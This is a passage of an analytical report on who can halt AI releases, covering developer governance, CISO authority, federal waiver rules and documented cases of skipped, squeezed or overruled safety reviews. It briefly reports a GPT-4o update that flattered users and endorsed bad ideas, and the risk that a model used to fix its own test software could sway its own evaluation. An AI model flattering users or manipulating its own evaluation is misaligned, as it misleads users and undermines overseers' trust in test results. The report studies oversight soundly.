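| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | No | None in releases | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with specialists as needed | A leadership team | No | None in releases | Not stated | Not stated |
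| Amazon | The testing team | Senior leadership | No | Receives reports of critical results | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | Planned risk owners | Not stated | Not stated | None in releases | Not stated | Not stated |

The last column is the easiest to improve. A company could leave the final say with its chief executive but promise that, when leadership overrules the reviewers, it will announce within a month that they objected and why it went ahead, omitting technical details that would help an attacker. The promise would require nothing for launches where everyone agreed, and it would give outsiders the first reliable count of how often executives overrule their own reviewers.

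### How outsiders grade the rules

In 2025, the French nonprofit SaferAI rated the developers' risk management on how well they identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest at 35%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. SaferAI considered none of them better than weak.

The Future of Life Institute uses the same four headings to judge safety frameworks, as part of a wider index with 37 indicators. For the 2026 edition, seven experts graded the evidence available up to 3 June, and the institute averaged their marks.

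| Developer | Safety framework, 2026 | Governance and accountability, 2026 | Overall, 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | B | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | C | C |
| Meta | C− | D+ | D+ | D |
| xAI | D | F | F | D |

Three of the four indicators in the governance column concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's structure and mandate. The question of who can stop a release fits better under risk governance, one of the four indicators behind the safety framework grade. Anthropic's B− is therefore weak evidence of whether its officer could stop a launch. The index also leaves out Microsoft and Amazon.

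The graders aren't neutral, either. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Sneha Revanur, one of the seven experts, is president of Encode, whose lawyers helped write the September report criticising OpenAI's nonprofit. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but the specific findings are more useful than the letter grades because readers can check them against the companies' own documents.

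One finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. The institute's first recommendation to OpenAI is to end leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). That change alone would give the final say to a group whose members the chief executive appoints every year. Unless OpenAI first changed how it chooses them, the chief executive could achieve the same result as an override by appointing more agreeable reviewers.

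## How much authority security chiefs have in companies that deploy AI

Few organisations that use AI have anything like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. A bank, retailer or hospital usually buys its AI from a supplier, and its CISO's power over a launch depends on the steps every new tool has to go through.

### From request to launch

Suppose a hospital department wants an AI tool that listens to consultations and drafts the doctors' notes. The department files a request naming the supplier and the data involved, and someone assigns the request a risk tier, which determines how closely it is reviewed. This tool handles patients' records, so it should go into a high tier. The security team assesses it, an AI committee discusses it, and the head of the department signs off on the launch. Whoever sets the tier has a good deal of power, because a request in the lowest tier may never reach the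 CISO.

A chief information security officer (CISO) can refuse an AI tool most firmly by blocking access to it. More than 90% of organisations don't give staff blanket access to AI applications, according to IANS polls of security executives, although about a quarter allow most tools and block only a few. If a hospital blocks every AI tool until the CISO approves it, a department has to ask before launching one.

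The security assessment gives the CISO another chance to stop the launch. Gu wants companies to ask whether the supplier separates its customers' data, and whether deleting a document also deletes the numerical version that the AI system searches. A CISO who finds the answers unsatisfactory can refuse to connect the tool to the patient records. Because the tool is useless without the records, this may stop the launch even at a hospital where the CISO's official role is only to advise.

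CISOs probably have the least authority when a committee makes the decision. IANS reports that half of organisations have a dedicated AI governance committee, which typically includes the legal, compliance, data and business teams. If the committee outvotes the CISO, nobody has to sign an override, because no single executive rejected the CISO's advice.

### What surveys measure

ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and risk, polled more than 3,400 people in these fields worldwide (ISACA, 2026). Of those polled, 56% didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. Another 39% didn't know whether a documented process existed, according to KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find*.

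The 56% is less alarming than it looks because many of the respondents audit systems or advise on privacy, and the engineers who would switch the system off may know how long it takes. The 12% is more worrying, since auditors should know about a tested shutdown process. Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down* reports that 21% of 681 European respondents said they could halt a system within half an hour.

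Forrester's *CISOs Have Plenty Of Work To Do In An AI-Driven Future* forecasts that many CISOs will take the blame for harm caused by AI agents. In an ISACA survey, half of the respondents in Oceania said that boards and executive leadership were ultimately accountable.

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA, 2026 | Over 3,400 audit, security, privacy and governance staff | How quickly the organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident | 56% don't know | Professional body that sells training and certificates |
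| Deloitte, 2025–26 | 662 senior technology leaders at large organisations | Which functions are critical to their objectives, now and in two years | 11% named legal, compliance and risk | Consulting |
| IANS, published 2026 | Security executives, number not given | Whether they block or allow AI tools by default | 56% block most | Advice to security chiefs |
| Forrester, late 2025 | Generative AI decision-makers, number not given | Whether the uncontrolled spread of AI agents is a current challenge | 56% said yes | Research and advice |

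None of these results shows how often a CISO asked to stop an AI deployment or how often the deployment then stopped, and no public survey appears to measure this. The published figures mostly measure what people believe about their organisations. They leave out whom the CISO reports to, whether the CISO can block a deployment, and how often AI goes live before a security review.

A survey that did count stops could still mislead readers about a CISO's authority. Suppose the CISO of one bank asks for ten stops in a year and gets six, while the CISO of another asks for two and gets both. The second CISO got every stop requested, but may have learned to ask only when everyone already agrees. The survey would therefore also need to count the deployments each CISO had serious doubts about, and those each CISO learned of only after launch.

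### Losing authority without an override

Employees can avoid a review by using a tool that nobody approved. A CISO can't stop them from pasting customer complaints into an AI website at home, for example. ISACA's figures suggest that employees have many opportunities to do this, though they don't measure it directly. KBI.Media reports that 90% of respondents believe employees in their organisation use AI, which includes approved use. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that 38% of organisations have a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. In Europe, a third of organisations don't require employees to disclose their AI use, according to Compare the Cloud.

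Gu warns that approved tools can cause a similar problem when a company approves AI for one purpose and then lets people quietly use it for many others. The hospital's note-taking tool might start in one clinic with patients' consent and later record staff meetings. Nobody files a new request, because the hospital already has the tool.

A supplier can also add AI to software that a company approved years ago. Suppose a retailer uses an online service to handle customers' emails, and an update adds an assistant that reads them and drafts replies. The retailer hasn't bought anything new, so the purchase review that would normally alert the CISO doesn't happen. BCG counts such embedded features among the outside dependencies that companies need to manage. In Deloitte's survey, 63% of technology leaders said their reliance on suppliers had grown over the past year. The retailer's best protection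 is probably a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of new AI features and keep them off until the retailer turns them on.

In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget called it impracticable to report every use of AI in off-the-shelf products. It let federal agencies report 20 common kinds of use collectively, unless a particular use was high-impact. The 20 include writing code and managing security controls, and a security chief would want to know about both in some detail.

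Exceptions to security rules weaken the CISO's authority more slowly. Suppose a bank's CISO grants 20 new one-year exceptions to the AI security rules each year, and the bank renews three-quarters of those that expire. The number of open exceptions will grow towards 80, where 20 lapse each year and 20 new ones replace them. If the bank renewed only half, the number would settle at 40. Nobody has overruled the CISO in either case, and each renewal may look reasonable by itself. Deloitte suggests that companies track the number of unresolved policy exceptions, which would at least let the board see when that number is rising.

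### A federal rule that requires a stop

US federal agencies provide better evidence than the surveys because they have to publish lists of their AI uses. Vought's April 2025 memorandum to agencies, M-25-21, also sets out when they should switch a system off. This rule covers high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, their safety or critical infrastructure.

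For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects and keep monitoring it. It must also train operators, provide suitable human oversight, let people appeal where appropriate and collect feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to put these minimum practices in place. They had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that didn't comply by then.

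The rule covers more than security and gives the security chief no veto. An agency's AI board must include someone from the cybersecurity office, but the agency's deputy head chairs it. An independent reviewer inside the agency comments on the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must see those comments but doesn't have to follow them. Although this review is advisory, the rule's requirement to stop is binding. The authorization to operate, which covers the whole information system, remains a separate process.

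An agency can avoid the stop if its chief AI officer grants a waiver from one or more of the practices. The officer must first assess the particular system and find in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this duty, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver with the reasons for it.

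M-25-21 sets much better terms for waivers than most exceptions get, but the wrong person may be granting them. The Columbia investigators wanted waivers to come from people with no responsibility for the schedule, but M-25-21 gives that power to an official whose duties include promoting the use of AI.

Agencies have two other, easier ways to avoid the practices. A small, short pilot is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. An agency can also decide that a use isn't high-impact. If the memorandum presumes that the use is high-impact, an official must send the chief AI officer written documentation of the decision, and the agency must publish a summary. The chief AI officer can reverse the decision at any time.

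### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies made little visible use of waivers. After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, described one waiver, in which the Department of Energy let a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory skip its independent review. The tool didn't need a waiver, because the department listed it as not high-impact.

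Veterans Affairs, which reported 215 of the government's 445 high-impact uses according to Government Executive (2026), retired four deployed uses or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that didn't meet the requirements. But the Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use still hadn't met all the requirements after the deadline, and several large departments had published no update. An agency that misses the deadline is supposed to turn the system off itself, but M-25-21 sets no penalty if it doesn't.

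Relabelling was much more common than waivers. The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records system. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the government-wide list for 2025 contained 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact but determined were not. Some of these decisions were surely right, but officials who want to keep a tool have a reason to relabel it, because changing a label is easier than justifying a waiver every year.

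Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found 32 uses that had moved out of the higher-risk category between agencies' 2024 and 2025 lists. For more than half of them, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. The report also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 lists lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Missing information doesn't prove that a system went untested, and agencies first published those lists before the deadline. Still, this is probably the closest thing to an official figure on how often AI goes into use before its review is complete.

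Agencies had struggled with the previous rule too. The Biden administration's budget office gave year-long extensions to 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024). That was more than half of the uses that needed the safeguards. The first government-wide list that year had 227 such uses, according to MeriTalk's *Feds double AI use cases in 2024 to 1700*, and Brookings later counted 351.

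Agencies can now avoid the high-impact label more easily. In August 2026 the government's personnel office told them that most AI for hiring isn't high-impact, including AI that evaluates applicants, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The office reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's review is the real basis for the decision. Froude's *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026) calls a similar defence by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) a fallacy. An agency could test the argument by having officials decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's output. If their decisions differed much from those made with the output, the AI would matter more than the "not high-impact" label implies.

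The updated AI inventory that DHS published in July, three months late, shows how the ways out of the requirements can be used together. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from a mobile identity tool without explanation and deleted its earlier description of the safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", although it had been in use since September 2025.

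ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One had scored immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond, and the other had screened résumés since January. DHS didn't answer FedScoop's request for comment, and outsiders can't tell whether ICE retired the tools because of the rule or because it no longer wanted them.

In September a new DHS directive gave the department's chief AI officer the power to waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on particular uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop (*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, 2026) that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and has no expiry date. A waiver must still be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's yearly certification should still apply to waivers of the minimum practices, but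 a waiver of one of the department's own bans could last indefinitely. The National Archives, by contrast, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

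## Whether warnings are overridden when a launch date is near

Federal agencies at least have to list their waivers. AI developers publish no count of the launches that executives approved against a reviewer's advice, so the known cases come from court testimony, anonymous sources in newspapers and a few admissions by the companies. News reports often treat three different events as one:

- A reviewer objected, and an executive overruled the objection.
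- The company skipped a review that its rules required.
- The company held the review but squeezed it into so little time that the reviewers were unlikely to find much.

Overruling a warning and skipping a review are both overrides. Squeezing the time for a review is not strictly an override, because a rushed reviewer may not find anything to object to. This also makes it the hardest of the three to detect afterwards, since the file contains a completed review and no dispute.

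### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint review process run by a Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that models above certain capability thresholds had to go to the board before they were first released or used in a product. Staff at both companies documented for the board the risks they had found and how they had dealt with them.

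Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, before the board had evaluated it. She didn't think the model had posed a huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), but she worried about the precedent because more powerful models would follow. Her testimony fits a Fortune (2023) report, published soon after Bing's chatbot launched, that users in India appeared to have encountered it months earlier.

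OpenAI's directors learned of the India test by chance. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned the test. The episode was one of the reasons the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. According to Windows Central, OpenAI's lead counsel disputed allegations about the dismissal, but it is unclear whether those included the allegations about the India test.

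Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India is the best-documented case of a skipped review at a frontier developer, but it is less clear that anyone at OpenAI chose to skip the review, because Microsoft ran the test. A joint board works only if both companies consult it before a release, and the company that controls the product can release it without doing so. In its 2023 description of the board, Microsoft said the board had reviewed GPT-4 but didn't mention India. That is consistent with a skipped review if the board reviewed the model after the test and before the general release. The public evidence doesn't show why Microsoft went ahead, so blaming a launch date would be a guess.

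### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

In the other case involving the Deployment Safety Board, the review probably did take place, though the case is often described as a second skipped review. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go before the board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that the two men's accounts didn't match. To be safe, she made sure the board reviewed the model.

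Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the court a different version, in which Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Molo asked David Schizer about it, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Piedmont Exedra reports that Schizer thought a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was assuming that Molo's facts were right and had no knowledge of his own about the model.

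Murati is the only first-hand witness behind both her own account and that of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. His 52-page memo to the directors in 2023 accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says that he got the story from her, never asked Kwon, and doesn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the board. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position on the review.

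Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" under cross-examination. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted that verdict and dismissed his claims. The court therefore never decided whose account of the safety board was true. Musk said he would appeal.

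Even on Murati's account, the review survived only because a senior executive doubted what the chief executive had told her and checked. OpenAI's later rules handle this better by letting the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decide whether a model needs review. It is unclear how much the older board's approval was worth. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that that board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026).

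In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of omitting safeguards against the model acting on its own, which the *Preparedness Framework* required for models rated High. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. It said its tests indicated that this model couldn't, and its Safety Advisory Group had reached the same conclusion. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If OpenAI's account is right, nobody overruled the reviewers, because they had agreed that the safeguards weren't needed.

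Publishing safety results late does not show that a company skipped its review, though people confuse the two. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, about three weeks later. Critics said the delay broke a public commitment, but Google said it had run the tests.

### Testing squeezed into a week

GPT-4o, which OpenAI planned to launch in May 2024, was the first big test of the company's new *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and staff completed the evaluations for catastrophic risk in a single week. According to a *Washington Post* report carried by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team felt pressed to hurry to meet the launch date.

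A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave the newspaper a more favourable account. The team realised in April that time would be short. It held dry runs, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the SAG that it would have little time to read the results. He said the week was long enough to finish the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team didn't want to work that way again. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future.

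The team had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested. This was a good idea because reviewers could reject the new version without delaying the launch, which gave executives much less reason to override a warning.

The promised extra time doesn't seem to have lasted. In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups now had days instead of months to assess new models. Some testers had less than a week with o3 before its planned release. GPT-4 had received about six months of testing, and testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to one person who took part. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that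 it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

How far automation can make up for lost time depends on how hard a flaw is to find. In a hypothetical example, testers have the same chance of finding a certain flaw on each day of testing and need 60 days on average to find it.

| Average time to find the flaw | Chance of finding it in 7 days | Chance of finding it in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
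| 60 days | 11% | 95% |
| 6 days, if automation makes testing ten times as fast | 69% | Almost 100% |

Cutting testing from 180 days to 7 without missing more flaws would require working about 26 times as fast. That is plausible for a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark, but much less so for abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which are the ones that long, open-ended testing is most likely to reveal.

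Anthropic has faced a similar problem to OpenAI's. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, it disclosed that staff working under time pressure had used the model extensively to repair the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit this to influence its own evaluation, but found no sign that this had happened. Still, using a model to help test itself is a new way for a deadline to weaken a review, and the practice will become more tempting as models get better at the work.

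### Objections that executives set aside

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. Its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says that the automated tests had looked good and users in a trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery, so leaders had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results. They decided to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

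*The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that users of this version had been more likely to come back each day, and that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found it too eager to validate people. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics are good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to measure flattery directly.

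This is the clearest admitted case of an AI company setting aside its reviewers' doubts. But the testers had reported an impression and hadn't formally recommended a delay, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention a deadline. OpenAI went ahead because of the numbers, a mistake that a company with no launch date could also make.

The reported warning about Bing's chatbot is a less direct example because it was one business partner's advice to another. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in building GPT-4 into Bing because it might give inaccurate and unpredictable answers. Microsoft launched in February 2023. Test users soon found that the answers went wrong in long conversations, and Microsoft limited them to five inputs per chat and 50 a day, according to IBTimes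 UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. The warning seems to have been sound, but the public knows of it through a newspaper's sources.

xAI has produced only hints. In January 2026, when its chatbot Grok was making sexualised images of real people on request, CNN cited an unnamed source who said that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" in Grok. That describes an attitude towards safeguards, which is weaker evidence than an objection to a particular release.

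### The login flaw at Microsoft

In June 2024, Renee Dudley reported a case for ProPublica from ordinary software that shows in more detail how a company can persuade itself not to fix a security flaw. Andrew Harris, a security specialist at Microsoft, realised in 2016 that an attacker who controlled a certain server on a customer's premises could forge login tokens and enter the customer's cloud accounts as any employee, leaving almost no trace.

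Harris reported this to Microsoft's security response centre. The centre decided the problem wasn't a vulnerability that needed a fix, because an attacker would first have to break into the server. Harris then asked the product managers to tell customers they could protect themselves by switching off a feature that let employees log in once for both their office network and the cloud.

According to Harris, the managers agreed the problem was serious but objected that the warning would alert hackers, annoy users and endanger Microsoft's chance of a large government contract. He warned some customers himself, and the New York Police Department switched the feature off.

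Harris left Microsoft in August 2020. That December, investigators found that Russian hackers had entered US government networks through software from another company, SolarWinds. The hackers then used the weakness Harris had described to take data from several agencies. Microsoft didn't dispute the findings of ProPublica's article, but told ProPublica that its experts had assessed the issue several times and that its decisions had matched the industry consensus. The company's promise to put security above other features came after the attack.

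In this case, which people who favour a security veto often cite, a veto would have helped only if the right person had held it. Microsoft had a specialist security team to judge such reports, and that team sided against Harris. The pressure came from a sale rather than a launch date, since customers had been using the product for years.

### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger the next morning, when temperatures were forecast to be below freezing. The engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape. They wanted to wait until the seals were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, because the coldest earlier launch, at that temperature, had shown the worst leak.

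NASA's managers disputed the evidence because a booster had also leaked on a launch at 75°F and the engineers couldn't quantify the danger. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private for about half an hour. The most senior of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed, without polling the engineers, to recommend the launch, and faxed NASA a signed statement. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

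Two things about that evening would matter in any launch decision. First, the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its rockets were ready, but Lund later testified that he had felt he had to prove they weren't. Second, the objection disappeared from the record, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know Thiokol had at first advised against launching. They would have known under NIST's rule that an assessor's original findings stay in the file.

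The engineers who warned against launching Challenger were also short of time, which accounts of a simple overruling tend to omit. They had only that afternoon to prepare their charts, which left out flights without seal damage and so hid much of the effect of temperature. In 1989, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley reanalysed the records of all 23 earlier flights for which there were data. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic seal failure at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. With another day, the engineers might have been able to give NASA the number it asked for.

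In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes that the managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. NASA and Thiokol had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and had each time found reasons to accept them, until the damage seemed normal. On this account, much of the effect of schedule pressure came years before the final telephone call, so a rule about that call alone would have come too late. A rule about only the final release decision may also come too late when a company has renewed the same security exceptions every year.

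### How strong the cases are

| Case | Kind | Security in the strict sense? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | Skipped | No, a general safety review | Sworn testimony |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Disputed attempt to skip | No, a general safety review | Sworn testimony from one first-hand witness |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Alleged skipping of safeguards | Yes | Published rules that the two sides read differently |
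| GPT-4o, 2024 | Squeezed | In part, since the tests covered cyberattacks | Anonymous sources and a partial admission |
| o3, 2025 | Squeezed | In part | Anonymous sources; OpenAI defends the result |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Squeezed | In part | The company's own disclosure |
| Bing's chatbot, 2023 | Overruled, loosely | No | Anonymous sources |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Overruled | No | The company's own admission |
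| Microsoft login flaw, 2016–20 | Overruled | Yes | A named engineer; findings undisputed |
| Challenger, 1986 | Overruled after a squeezed review | No, physical safety | A presidential commission |

No executive is on record as overruling a CISO in any of the AI cases. The well-documented cases concern general safety or a chatbot's flattery, and the only dispute entirely about security is over what a rule meant. Applying these cases to the insurer's agent assumes that executives treat warnings about leaked records the same way they treat warnings about flattery. They may take warnings about leaks more seriously, because a breach is easier to picture and customers can sue over it.

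### Research on deadlines and risk

Laboratory experiments offer little evidence that time pressure alone makes people reckless. Ben Zur and Breznitz (1981) gave people 8, 16 or 32 seconds to choose between gambles, and those with the least time chose more cautiously. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann, in *Tempus Fugit* (2013), found that time pressure did not affect choices between possible gains and made people more risk-averse when they could only lose. For gambles that mixed gains and losses, the effect depended on how the experimenters described them.

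These results are weak evidence about launches. The head of claims has three days to think, which is plenty. But with a launch date near, there is more to lose by waiting, and someone else bears most of the loss if the release goes wrong. The experiments reproduced neither condition.

This kind of research applies better to reviewers, because a near launch date shortens the time they have. Mäntylä and colleagues (2014) had 54 people review software requirements and write test cases, with and without time pressure. Under pressure they worked much faster, with no significant drop in quality. This supports OpenAI's claim that a compressed week can be enough, but the researchers limited their conclusion to well-structured, straightforward tasks, and looking for an unknown way to misuse a new model is neither well structured nor straightforward.

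The best field evidence comes from medicine. US law sets deadlines for the Food and Drug Administration to review new drugs, and approvals cluster just before them. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The agency's staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some errors but stood by their main conclusion. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the study is evidence that decisions made against a deadline turn out worse, even when reviewers have the legal power to refuse approval.

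Executives may also learn the wrong lesson from a launch that goes well. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional manager who, short of time, had launched a spacecraft without investigating a possible problem. Some read that the mission failed, some that it succeeded, and some that it succeeded only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decision. An executive who overrides a sound warning and sees no harm result will probably find the next warning easier to dismiss.

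Surveys of software companies suggest that releasing products with known flaws is routine. In 2020 the research firm ESG questioned 378 developers and security staff in North America for Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in software. Nearly half (48%) said their organisation regularly released code it knew to be vulnerable. The most common reason, which 54% gave, was to meet a critical deadline and fix the flaw later, while 49% said the flaws posed very little risk. A 2025 survey of more than 1,500 people for Checkmarx, which sells similar tools, put the share of organisations that knowingly ship vulnerable code at 81%.

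Both survey sponsors profit if companies worry about this. The surveys also measure something much broader than overrides, because the questions count trivial flaws along with grave ones, and would count a signed risk acceptance that the security team supported. They do show that people in the industry readily name deadlines as a reason, which is more than the AI cases establish.

Releasing first and repairing later can also be sensible. In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), Arora, Caulkins and Telang pointed out that a patch costs almost nothing to copy, so a seller with many customers gains by launching early and repairing every copy afterwards. This reasoning fails when fixing the flaw doesn't undo the damage. Patching the insurer's agent won't retrieve the records the agent has already emailed out, and no patch can recover a model's stolen weights.

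### Why the cases give no rate

Overrides that end badly tend to become public through investigations, lawsuits or angry former employees. Harmless overrides and warnings that executives heeded usually remain private, though there are exceptions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Zico Kolter's testimony about two requested delays became public only because of Musk's lawsuit.

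Public cases reveal little about how often executives override warnings. For example, two hypothetical industries might each receive 100 serious warnings before a launch. Executives override 30 in the first and 80 in the second, but companies in the second are better at keeping secrets, so both could have the same number of public cases.

| | Careful industry | Careless industry |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings overridden | 30 | 80 |
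| Overrides that end badly | 3 | 8 |
| Overrides that become public | 3, of which 2 ended badly | 3, of which 2 ended badly |
| Warnings heeded | 70 | 20 |
| Heeded warnings that become public | 2 | 2 |

In both industries, only a tenth of overrides end badly. Outsiders see the same five cases in each, and if they took those at face value, they would conclude that executives override 60% of warnings and that two-thirds of overrides end badly. The first figure is wrong for both industries, and the second is far too high.

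Real cases show that frontier developers and their partners have skipped a required review at least once, set aside reviewers' doubts at least once, and compressed their testing several times. These are minimum counts, so they can't be used to calculate what percentage of warnings are overridden, whether about security or anything else.

The effect of a near launch date is even harder to isolate. Companies schedule most reviews shortly before release, so most overrides would happen close to a launch date even if the date had no effect on executives' decisions. A fair test would compare equally serious warnings that arrived at different distances from the planned date and check whether executives rejected the late ones more often. The records of Microsoft's final security reviews would be a good source. The company would have to include products that never shipped, or the comparison would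 miss warnings that executives took seriously enough to cancel the release.

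## What happened when developers did delay or halt

In the spring of 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said it had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, and that waiting for the answers had also delayed the model. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back.

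OpenAI hasn't published which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why. The trial ended in May 2026, so both requests came before the Hugging Face incident and Astra. The committee was then about two years old and had made roughly one formal request a year.

The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays managers could easily accept. Kolter described requests, although the committee has the power to require a halt. A delay that management opposed would test that power, but no such case is public.

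Asking for more data may be the more useful of the committee's two methods. As long as a release has to wait for the final review, the committee can delay it this way without accusing anyone of carelessness or giving management a formal objection to fight. But such delays leave little record, so counting only formal requests would understate the committee's influence.

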